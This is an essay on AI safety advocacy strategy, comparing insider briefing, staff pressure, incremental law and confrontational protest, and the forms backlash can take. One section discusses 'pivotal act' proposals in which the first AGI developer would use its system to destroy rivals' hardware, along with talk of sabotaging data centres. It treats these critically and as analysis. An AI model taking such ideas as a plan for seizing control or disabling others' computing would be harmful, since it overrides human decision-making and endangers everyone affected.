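# Informing, Insider Influence and Gradual Law-making versus Confrontation in AI Safety, and the Risk of Backlash

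## The routes to influence and what backlash means

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms range from cyberattacks and engineered diseases to the loss of human control over machines more capable than their makers, and some people in the field think human extinction is a real possibility. Many people in the field do technical research. Others try to change what companies and governments do, but they disagree about how. Some brief officials, take jobs at the companies or help draft modest laws. Others march, go on hunger strike outside company offices or block the doors. Advocates of the quieter methods fear that confrontation will provoke a backlash that leaves the cause worse off. Advocates of confrontation answer that the companies have kept developing AI at full speed despite years of polite advice.

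### Who decides

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best known, train the most capable general AI models. Their executives choose what to train, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. They could halt a project immediately, but if only one company halts, a rival may take the lead.

Executives depend in turn on a small number of senior researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that the most sought-after have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they criticise company strategy in public and largely go unpunished. Employees told Curi that they had helped to push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Both accounts may be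 partly right, and employees have some reason to overrate their influence. Their leverage is also limited. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

According to Anthropic, a company's board of directors selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, who then hires and manages everyone else. A board can therefore replace the person who makes the company's decisions. Who controls the board varies by company. At Anthropic, stockholders share the choice of directors with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board.

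Legislators can bind every developer in their jurisdiction at once, which no company can do, but they are slow and their laws are harder to enforce abroad. Officials move faster because they write detailed rules, test models and decide what governments buy, but a new administration can undo their work in a day. Here, "AI actors" means developers, their staff and funders, legislators and officials.

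Voters are outside that circle, but they choose the legislators and can make it politically risky to ignore a subject, provided they care about it. Political scientists call the amount of attention people give an issue its salience, as distinct from the side they take. A voter may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and never think about it again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk (the danger of extinction or permanent ruin) lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

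### From briefing to blockade

Campaigners usually divide their methods into an inside game and an outside game. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) describes the inside game as building trust with insiders and looking for compromises, and the outside game as applying external pressure and being willing to be adversarial. Douglas places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, but acknowledges that real strategies differ in many other ways.

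That concession matters because a single scale conflates whether people are inside or outside a decision with whether they are friendly or hostile. The inside route is influence through people who already take part in the decision, such as company staff, officials and advisers. The outside route is pressure from people with no part in it, such as voters and protesters. People on either route can be friendly or hostile, so an employee may be hostile and a protester friendly. When demonstrators gathered for Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, one carried a sign reading "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that such signs treated the company as an ally in need of a scolding.

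Informing AI actors is one of three quiet routes to influence. It means giving them evidence and arguments, for example by briefing a senator's staff, and leaving the decision to them. They face no penalty for refusing, so informing them works only if they lacked the information and would act differently once they had it.

Staff pressure is any attempt by a company's employees to change its conduct through argument, letters, refusal, resignation or disclosure. An argument over lunch is close to informing, while a resignation deprives the company of labour that it cannot easily replace. A letter falls somewhere between the two. Curi reported that more than 1,000 employees backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". They threatened nothing by signing, but they showed their executives how many of them supported it.

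Incremental legislation is law made in small steps, each narrower than the campaigners' final aim. Someone who wants governments to license every large training run might first seek a duty to publish safety plans, then independent audits, and ask for licences only once an agency exists that could issue them. According to Curi's report, OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California, which would fit the early stages of such a plan. The risk is that legislators consider the matter closed after these early steps.

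Confrontational advocacy is campaigning that disrupts, shames or obstructs its target in order to create pressure. It can succeed without changing the target's views if the target decides that giving way would be less harmful to them than holding out. Direct intervention is an act meant to stop or redirect AI development by itself, without first getting decision-makers to agree or give way, as when a saboteur cuts the power to a data centre.

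Many acts fall between two routes. An open letter can inform readers by setting out evidence, or apply mild public pressure by naming companies and demanding that they stop. A public resignation begins as staff pressure and becomes outside pressure once the person has left and is speaking to reporters. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in 2026 combined both kinds of pressure, because Coxon publicly attacked the company's safety practices and several colleagues who had stayed endorsed the criticism.

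A lawful march belongs to the outside route, but it need not be very confrontational. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered nationwide rallies where protesters stood outside OpenAI's headquarters and asked Congress for regulation, which is an ordinary democratic request. A hunger strike obstructs nobody, but it is more confrontational than a march because the striker tries to shame the target into yielding. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Elliot Callender began a fast there in November 2026 and said he would end it if any one of his eight conditions was met. His strike still depended on someone else's decision, so it was not direct intervention.

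Blockades are the hardest to classify. People who sit in front of an office door for a morning delay very little research and mostly want an audience, so their blockade is confrontational advocacy. If the same people kept a data centre shut for as long as they could, with the shutdown itself as the aim, that would be direct intervention.

### From inside work to public campaigning

For most of its history, AI safety advocacy relied on insider influence. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, without asking anyone to stop building it. *FLI Open Letters*, the institute's catalogue, lists 11,251 signatures for the letter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars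 over the following decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and the money produced a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the inside route with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the testing and disclosure requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to test models. Safety researchers within the companies also won computing power for their own work. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's order, and the EU began softening and delaying the AI Act.

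The turn towards the public began in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies did not agree to it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The institute wrote that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

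In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said its staff had drafted the letter in consultation with experts including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It also denied wanting to halt all AI research or products already on sale. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The text leaked early and people added false names to the list, but the total later reached 31,810. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, refused to sign. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter asked for too little.

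No pause followed, but six months later Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers might be winning a longer campaign. The letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI, voters were raising the subject with pollsters, and the White House had called in technology executives to make safety commitments. It is unclear how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT had been released only four months before it and GPT-4 only days before, and either might have alarmed voters and officials on its own.

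The letter put the demand for a halt in front of the public, and new groups took it up. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to campaign for an international pause by legal means. Stop AI, a more radical group, explicitly favours civil disobedience (UnHerd, 2026). These groups grew slowly at first. In June 2025 Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence) that no mass movement existed yet, partly because most people were still enjoying their new AI tools.

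The pace picked up soon afterwards. Hunger strikers appeared outside company offices later in 2025, and a new Future of Life Institute statement, this time calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, has since gathered 134,015 signatures. By April 2026 safety advocates were courting a mass audience through social video, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In November *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), by a former campaign manager for New York mayor Zohran Mamdani, urged the field to build political power against the companies and stop expecting OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally.

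Funding has lagged behind. Douglas points out that Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety work, has never directly paid for campaigning for a pause. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Neither writer is neutral, since both want more outside work and Gates founded a group that does it. But Pho (2026), reporting from Callender's tenth day without food in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, also noticed a gap between how urgent advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures.

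### Four kinds of backlash

Backlash, strictly, is a reaction to advocacy that leaves its aim worse off than if the advocacy had not happened. An angry crowd or a hostile headline does not yet meet that definition. Four separate things can go wrong:

1. The public turns against the cause. People hear about a protest and come to oppose the law that the protesters wanted. Surveys can detect this if the pollsters ask about the law.
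2. The public turns against the group alone. This harms the aim only if the lost goodwill later costs something, such as members, donations or a hearing with officials. Surveys have to ask about the group and the policy separately.
3. The target hardens or cuts off access. Executives stop taking meetings, or officials drop an adviser whose friends have embarrassed them. Opinion polls are useless here, and the evidence has to come from documents, testimony and changes in what the company or ministry does.
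4. Opponents organise. Counter-mobilisation is organised opposition, such as lobbying or campaign spending, that a movement's success or threat sets off. It leaves financial records.

In August 2025, Transformer reported, a network of political spending groups called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its purpose was to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose the rest. The records show the backers' motives less clearly than their funding, and protesters may have had little to do with it. Even a modest bill can threaten profits, so incremental legislation can also provoke this kind of backlash, even without disruptive protests.

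A protest can make a group less popular while increasing support for its cause, though reporters often treat dislike of the group as dislike of the cause. Suppose a group blocks the road to a data centre to demand a law that would license large AI models. Of 1,000 people polled beforehand, 300 favour the law, 200 oppose it and 500 have no opinion. The blockade leads the news for a week. Of the 500 without an opinion, 130 come to favour the law and 70 come to oppose it, while 20 earlier supporters switch sides out of annoyance. Support for the law has now risen to 410 and opposition to 290, while the number of people who think well of the group has fallen from 250 to 120.

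The group has lost more than half its admirers, while the law it supports has gained 110 supporters and 90 opponents. A well-funded lobby might try to recruit those opponents. Both gains came mostly from the issue becoming more salient. A disliked group may also help or hurt the moderate groups in the same movement, which scholars discuss as the radical flank effect.

### Kinds of evidence

The invented poll rests on the convenient assumption that only the blockade changed anyone's mind that week. In real cases, researchers can't observe what would have happened without the protest, so they have to estimate it.

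In a randomised experiment, researchers create the comparison themselves. They might show a randomly chosen half of the participants a news report about a blockade and the other half a report about a peaceful march, then ask everyone the same questions. Since chance alone formed the two groups, a difference between them larger than chance would explain must come from the reports. Such experiments provide the best evidence available that one thing causes another, but they usually measure what ordinary people say a few minutes after reading a paragraph, which is quite different from how they vote or how a chief executive behaves. Researchers can also randomise which legislators receive a briefing, and then watch what those legislators do.

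In a before-and-after survey, pollsters question people before a real protest and again after it. Anything else that happened in between may explain a change in opinion, and a small change may be noise. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than four. A comparison group helps account for other events. If support for a law rises from 40% to 46% in cities that had a march and from 40% to 44% in cities that had none, the estimated effect of the march is two points. This estimate assumes that support would otherwise have risen equally in both sets of cities.

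In a natural experiment, a chance event determines which groups are exposed to the thing being studied. For example, campaigners might plan marches in fifty towns, and rain might keep people at home in half of them. Rain falls on friendly and hostile towns alike, so a later difference in opinion or votes probably reflects the size of the marches. Researchers can use such events to study real behaviour over months or years. However, these events are rare, and researchers must show that the rain did not affect the outcome in some other way.

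A case history follows one campaign through its records and the memories of the people involved. It can show that something is possible and how it came about, but it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens, and weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Transformer cites Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks and the group declared that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with raising the profile of insulation so much that moderate groups won real changes in policy. That is plausible, but British gas prices also climbed steeply during the roadblocks in autumn 2021, and would have made insulation a topic anyway.

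People also choose which cases to cite. The head of PauseAI's British branch told Transformer that he takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which succeeded but took twenty years to win its first major law. Even so, case histories are nearly all the evidence available on hardened targets, because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies and researchers can't run a randomized trial of blockades on them.

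## The arguments for persuasion and for confrontation

Advocates of persuasion and of confrontation both argue largely from theory. They reason about how a rival company, an engineer or a legislator would respond to pressure, but few have tested that reasoning in the case of AI.

### The case against a pivotal act

The most extreme pressure on an AI company would come from another AI company. Some people in AI safety have argued that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do), should use it to shut down every other project. They call this a pivotal act, meaning one decisive action that stops others from building dangerous AI. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, set out their argument in three steps:

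1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, for instance with drones carrying small electromagnetic charges that ruin chips.

Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts the first two steps but rejects the third because it assumes the company has to do everything itself. A company close to AGI will probably have developed other startling capabilities. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch doesn't mind if humanity builds tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to build and use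 them.

He also thinks the plan would do damage long before anyone carried it out. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. Staff would suspect new colleagues with more conventional opinions. People who left would take news of the plan to rival companies. Those companies would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would race harder and take more risks to build a powerful system first. If the team did end up with such a system, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody intervened.

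One reader replied that this was a disagreement about the odds, not a fallacy as Critch had claimed. People who favour pivotal acts expect most institutions to keep ignoring extinction risk, in which case saying that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposed that many states and companies could each build part of a safeguard, such as a network of emitters that disables any machine running a rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI) as an example of a sufficient act, answered that Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers and deal with the countries that refused.

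Yudkowsky's reply weakens the example more than the argument about intentions. That argument is plausible but untested, since Critch knew of no leading company that had adopted such a plan. It is also only a limited objection to ordinary protest, because marchers who ask Congress to regulate AI are recruiting outsiders to help, which is roughly what Critch recommends. The argument applies much better to a group that secretly plans to sabotage data centres, since the companies would have good reason to fear the group and its members would have good reason to distrust one another.

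### Making enemies of AI researchers

A milder worry is that pressure will alienate the people who design AI. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished extrinsic measures, which are outside constraints or incentives such as laws, from intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build safe systems. Governments usually choose extrinsic measures because they assume that designers won't choose safe designs voluntarily, so somebody has to check compliance and punish offenders. But designers who approve of a measure comply with little enforcement, as most dog owners do with laws about cleaning up after their dogs, while those who resent it may comply badly or do more of what it forbids.

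As an example of that last possibility, Baum mentions a belief that an American constitutional ban on flag burning would lead more people to burn flags, as a protest against censorship. The United States has never adopted the ban, so this is a guess. Baum claims only that outside constraints can backfire, and he draws on other fields because so little research existed on AI developers. Experience in one of those fields, environmental protection, is a reason not to rely on tact. American environmentalists have long proposed pollution taxes in the hope that industry would mind them less than bans, but industry has largely escaped the taxes too. Companies often oppose a measure because it costs them money, even when its supporters are tactful.

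Baum proposes cultivating norms of safety among researchers, choosing messengers they respect and framing the message in ways that appeal to them. He also proposes stigmatizing harmful AI, which demonstrators outside an office could reasonably claim to be doing.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) directly addressed the fear of making enemies. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, had noticed that people willing to try to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence dismissed the idea of asking anyone to stop building dangerous ones. Her definition of slowing down included any general reduction in the speed of progress, any shift of effort towards less risky research, and any halt to a type of work until its safety was clear. She thought this was much less radical than it sounded. Societies have held back nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and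 a good deal of medical research out of caution, sometimes too much of it, despite large economic rewards for going ahead.

Grace quoted a prediction by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that a push to slow AI through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that in surveys the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction, so a call for caution serves many of their own aims. She also argued that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. In her view, people who call such a campaign a betrayal of friends in the industry should say instead that they might get punished for it. She added that if safety researchers can't risk offending the companies, plenty of people outside the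 field could do the campaigning.

The second answer rebuts the charge that advocates are disloyal, but it leaves open whether the punishment will come, how severe it will be and who will suffer it. The third depends on the companies distinguishing outside campaigners from the safety researchers they know. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, made the different objection that many of Grace's points defended AI policy in general, not slowing AI capabilities progress in particular. A person could accept all of those points and still think that a campaign for slower progress, unlike one for safety testing, would make enemies without achieving anything.

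Grace also questioned whether the companies are in an arms race. In her simple model, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then assumed that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that this destroys everything and each player loses ten units. The table gives one player's expected result.

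| | The other holds off | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold off** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

A player who builds alone loses one unit and has equal chances of gaining ten or losing ten, for an expected value of −1. Each player should therefore hold off if the other does and build if the other builds. On Grace's other numbers, which she says are made up, each player should build regardless of what the other does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, copy the other if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

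In this model, persuasion changes the players' estimates of disaster. Evidence that raises both estimates from 30% to 60% turns a race into a situation where each player would stop if it trusted the other to stop. Pressure, such as fines, legal delays and bad publicity, penalizes building. If the estimates stay at 30%, the penalty has to exceed four units before a player will refrain when its rival does, and seven before it will refrain while its rival builds. A protest that hurts only one company may therefore just give another the lead. Critch's worry about distrust matters most in the middle range, where each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

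### Exit, voice and capture

Many safety researchers avoid the problem of hostile companies by going to work for them. Grace is sceptical of this too, because if the usual argument for AI risk is right, a superhuman system will pursue its own goals however well-meaning the person who switches it on. She admits that the world is messier than that, and that she would still very much want "to be in the room to try".

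The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of the choice between staying and leaving. When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice for longer. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so a credible threat of exit strengthens voice. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first. For example, when parents who are unhappy with a public school move their children to a private one, the public school loses the parents who would have fought to improve it.

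The argument for staying at an AI company follows from the school example. If the most worried researchers leave, the company may replace them with less worried ones, and its executives will face fewer awkward questions. Those who leave also can no longer see unreleased models or the company's plans. Researchers who move to another frontier AI company still contribute to the same race, because they strengthen a competitor.

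Critics answer that people who join an organisation to change it often end up serving it, a process they call capture. This can happen without bribery, because salaries and shares give researchers a financial stake in the company's success, their friends work there, and they need the company's permission to use its models. After several years, a premise such as "someone will build this anyway, so it had better be us" may seem too obvious to argue about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, as saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

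Even researchers who keep their views may lend the company respectability. Transformer reported that some critics call this safetywashing, because the company can point to its safety staff while it develops more powerful models at full speed. Hirschman, drawing on the former official James Thomson, described something similar in the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war stayed on in the hope of being useful later. Their colleagues treated them as house dissenters, listening politely but discounting what they said in advance. President Johnson would greet one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". This arrangement let the doubters feel that they had done their duty and other officials feel that they had heard the opposing view.

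Hirschman's theory suggests what gives a safety researcher influence, though it doesn't settle whether the researcher should stay. A researcher who can block an unsafe release has power beyond voice. The influence of one who can only advise depends on being hard to replace and on managers believing that some decisions would make the researcher resign. A researcher who will never leave has given up much of that leverage. Capture makes this worse, because each new compromise looks small beside the last, and the researcher can keep moving the point at which they meant to resign.

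### Whether legislators need a constituency

Advocates of public campaigning also object that legislators can agree with everything in an insider's briefing and still do nothing. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, and PauseAI, a separate international group, reason roughly as follows. A legislator who takes on the AI industry uses up political capital, angers a wealthy opponent and may look foolish if the danger fails to appear. Voters will not reward the legislator, because few of them have ever mentioned the subject. A better briefing does not change these incentives. Acting becomes safe only when a visible body of voters cares about the issue, and somebody has to organise those voters.

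PauseAI reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group at its conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and PauseAI was raising money to build public support when it reported this, but the reasoning fits what most people know of politicians. Elmore adds that outside pressure helps people inside. The independent groups that test AI models rely on the companies' goodwill for access, and if the public distrusted the companies more, the companies might ask for the tests. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. It argues that most good safety practices are basic ideas that have been available from the start, and that somebody will have to enforce them because companies under competitive pressure haven't adopted them.

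Defenders of quiet work reply that its critics can't see it. *The invisible side of AI governance*, written from within the French organisation CeSIA, classes 70% of the group's work as invisible, mostly private memos and letters addressed to a single policymaker. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the memos accomplish anything.

The most developed case against a popular movement is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. Leicht doesn't think the old methods of persuasion still work well either. He thinks safety advocates did best in 2023, when they could shape a leader's first encounters with AI, as they did with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), he concedes that the safety coalition was very good at informing receptive policymakers but is poorly suited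 to fights that need leverage. But he thinks a mass movement would make matters worse, for four reasons.

One problem is that movements are rigid. People join a movement for a few vague ideas and specific demands, and they tend to see a change in those demands as a betrayal. But nobody yet knows which AI laws will be useful in the long run, because the technology keeps changing. A movement built in 2023 around a halt at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by now be defending an unworkable policy, and its leaders would struggle to explain a change of course. Road safety campaigners could justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no comparable way to measure reductions in extinction risk.

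Another is that people with other priorities may take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulated care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies than about losing control of a superintelligence, and the movement has to recruit them to succeed. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* found traditional safety concerns to be "a very junior partner" in the American coalition against AI, and cited Leicht's observation that environmental and labour groups have larger lobbies and constituencies.

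Leicht's third reason is that paid campaigning can discredit genuine public anger. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, after Steve Bannon, a populist broadcaster, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had channelled public opposition to it. Leicht believes this worked because senators thought the anger was genuine. If safety funders had paid to organise the opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as astroturfing (paid campaigning that poses as spontaneous), and politicians might then have discounted the real anger too. His last reason is guilt by association. Few people know the field well enough to distinguish a think tank from a group of protesters, particularly when the same donors fund both, so opponents could use any protester's mistake against the whole field.

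Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people. He cites Encode, which paired its youth advocacy with support for laws against child sexual abuse material. Artists could organise over copyright and workers over automation, without presenting themselves as part of an AI safety movement.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, that the organised constituencies that turn up will decide what it does, and that safety advocates' concerns will drop out if they stay away. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, argues for taking "side roads" through people's worries about their children and about data centres, because he says the direct approach has not worked. They are right that other people can build a movement even if safety advocates stay out. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes AI as rising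 in salience faster than any other issue, and safety funders plainly did not cause much of the public anger about AI.

Leicht's best example shows the value of public anger more clearly than the danger of organising it, because public pressure killed the moratorium and expert briefings alone might not have. His point about rigidity is harder to answer. To guard against a takeover, PauseAI organises around a single demand and can withdraw the right to its name from a local chapter that strays. Those rules may also make the movement slower to drop a demand that has stopped being useful. But political coalitions can survive a change of demand. Leicht says that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could not have transferred its diverse supporters to another issue, but many of them later regrouped behind Reform UK over immigration.

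### Small steps and sudden bursts

The two camps also make different assumptions about how laws change. The case for incremental legislation goes back to the political scientist Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom observed that officials can't list every possible policy and predict the results of each, and that they rarely agree about ultimate goals. So they compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do. People with different values can often agree on a small change, and if it goes wrong, the damage is small and they can correct it. Lindblom later added that many small changes in quick succession can transform a policy faster than infrequent large reforms.

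A duty on AI companies to publish safety plans fits this description. People who fear extinction and people who fear fraud can both vote for it, and officials will learn from the published plans what to require next. Yehezkel Dror, an early critic of Lindblom, replied in 1964 that small steps suit situations where existing policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the available remedies change much. AI meets none of those conditions well. The method also needs errors that officials survive and notice, and some people expect the first serious failure to control AI to leave no chance to learn from it.

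*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, argues instead that policy changes in bursts. A small circle of officials, companies and legislators usually controls a policy area and keeps it stable by sharing a flattering account of it. Change comes when attention rises, a new account takes hold, and courts, committees or state governments that had left the subject alone take it up. In the 1950s the circle that ran American nuclear power presented it as cheap, modern energy. Critics later drew attention to its dangers and took their case to regulators, courts and states. By the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors, though rising construction costs were also a major reason. Jones and Baumgartner also found that spending on most US federal programmes changed very little in a typical year, while spending on a few rose or fell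 sharply, much more often than a bell curve would predict.

Confrontation is more useful in this second picture, since it can raise attention and break up a comfortable circle. But Social Change Lab argues in Waging Nonviolence that disasters and scandals, which it calls trigger events, mostly amplify existing movements, as Chernobyl did for the campaign against nuclear power. A movement also needs shared grievances, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political system open to change. On that view, advocates should organise before the trigger event, because there may be no time afterwards.

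The two theories are easier to reconcile than the two camps. Policy may usually change in small steps and only rarely in bursts, and during a burst legislators use whatever drafts and trained officials are available, many of which come from years of quiet work. But incremental campaigners struggle to recruit supporters. Leicht points out that modest demands such as transparency and whistleblower protection don't rouse anyone, so the bills that are easiest to pass do little to build support for the next ones. Bursts can also favour the industry. The moratorium on state AI laws would have been a large and sudden change.

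### The radical flank effect

Social Change Lab argues for using both persuasion and confrontation. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report on AI campaigning, told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from tactical diversity. Some groups worked to make the idea of a climate emergency mainstream, while others bought shares in energy companies to vote on their policies or campaigned for green candidates. Rogers thinks the mixture held together because everyone agreed on the goal of limiting warming. AI campaigners have no such shared goal. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement divided between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction.

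When a movement mixes tactics, its radical groups can also affect how its moderate groups fare. The best-known study of this radical flank effect, published by the sociologist Herbert Haines in 1984, found that it can help moderates as well as harm them. Haines traced the outside income of seven major civil rights organisations in the United States from 1957 to 1970. As Black activists became more militant and riots spread in the 1960s, white donors, foundations and companies gave much more to moderate groups such as the National Urban League. Haines concluded that the radicals had made moderates look more acceptable and created a crisis that powerful people wanted someone reasonable to resolve. But money is only one measure of success, and the movement's legal victories in the same years may have attracted donors too.

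In the harmful version, onlookers who can't tell the groups apart blame all of them for the worst behaviour of any, and the authorities may crack down on the whole movement. Faunalytics' *Tactics From Social Movements* gives the example of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against Europe's largest animal testing company that sometimes used violence. The campaign hurt the company economically but provoked a police crackdown, alienated the public and ultimately failed.

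Whether moderates gain or lose therefore depends partly on how clearly people can distinguish them from the radicals. Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates when the distinction is clear, but doubts that it can be in AI safety, because the field is small and its groups share funders. Elmore, who used to work in animal advocacy, thinks this fear is exaggerated. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, praised the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up while the Humane League was campaigning against the same company, and neither seems to have ruined the other's work. That example involves lawful pressure and organisations with distinct identities, so it gives little reason to think that moderates would be unharmed by arson. Experiments and polls have since tested whether radicals help or harm moderates, mostly in climate campaigns.

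### An illustration: support times salience

A campaign that loses some public support may still put more pressure on legislators if it makes people care more about the issue. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that pressure equals support multiplied by salience, the share of voters who care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote. Before a disruptive protest, 60% of voters favour an AI law and salience is 5%. If caring is equally common among supporters and opponents, 3.0% of all voters both favour the law and care enough for it to affect their vote. The protest annoys people, so support falls to 57%, but salience rises to 8%. That group is now 57% of 8%, or about 4.6% of all voters, so pressure has risen by about half even though support has fallen.

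The result comes mostly from how low salience was at the start. Support fell by a twentieth of its original level while salience rose by three-fifths, and any salience above about 5.3% would have made up for the lost support. On a subject that few people vote on, the formula will nearly always favour whoever draws the most attention to it.

It also leaves out the law's opponents. If everyone who doesn't favour the law opposes it, committed opponents rise from 2.0% of voters to 3.4%, and the supporters' lead grows only from 1.0 point to 1.1. Opponents may also become more active than supporters. If the protest leaves 8% of supporters but 11% of opponents ready to vote on the issue, committed opponents outnumber committed supporters by 4.7% to 4.6%, and a legislator who counts votes should reject the law. An industry that responds with campaign money can give the legislator more reason to reject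 it without changing any voter's mind about AI.

The gain can also fade. If the news moves on and salience returns to 5% while support stays at 57%, pressure falls to 2.85, slightly lower than before the protest. The campaign then has to get its law passed while attention is high or keep people interested for longer. The formula also treats support for AI regulation as support for one particular law, but legislators can choose among many. Leicht warns that many policies would satisfy a public that wants AI regulated while doing little about the dangers that concern safety advocates, and a legislator under pressure may well pick one of those.

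## Experiments on informing legislators, officials and AI researchers

Researchers have run randomised experiments on state legislators, congressional offices, mayors and AI researchers to test whether information changes what these people do. Few of the experiments concerned AI, and those few measured attention or opinion. The evidence on decisions comes from experiments on other topics, such as tax collection and veterans' benefits.

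### Emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, describe an experiment from late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Two told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Two offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. The two control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each pair, one message stressed economic and international competition and the other stressed ethics. Every message also invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

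The Schiffs measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with offices that received only the background, offices that received expert information engaged 28% more and those that received a story engaged 34% more. The difference between the two was too small to show that either worked better. Legislators in both parties responded as readily to ethics as to competition.

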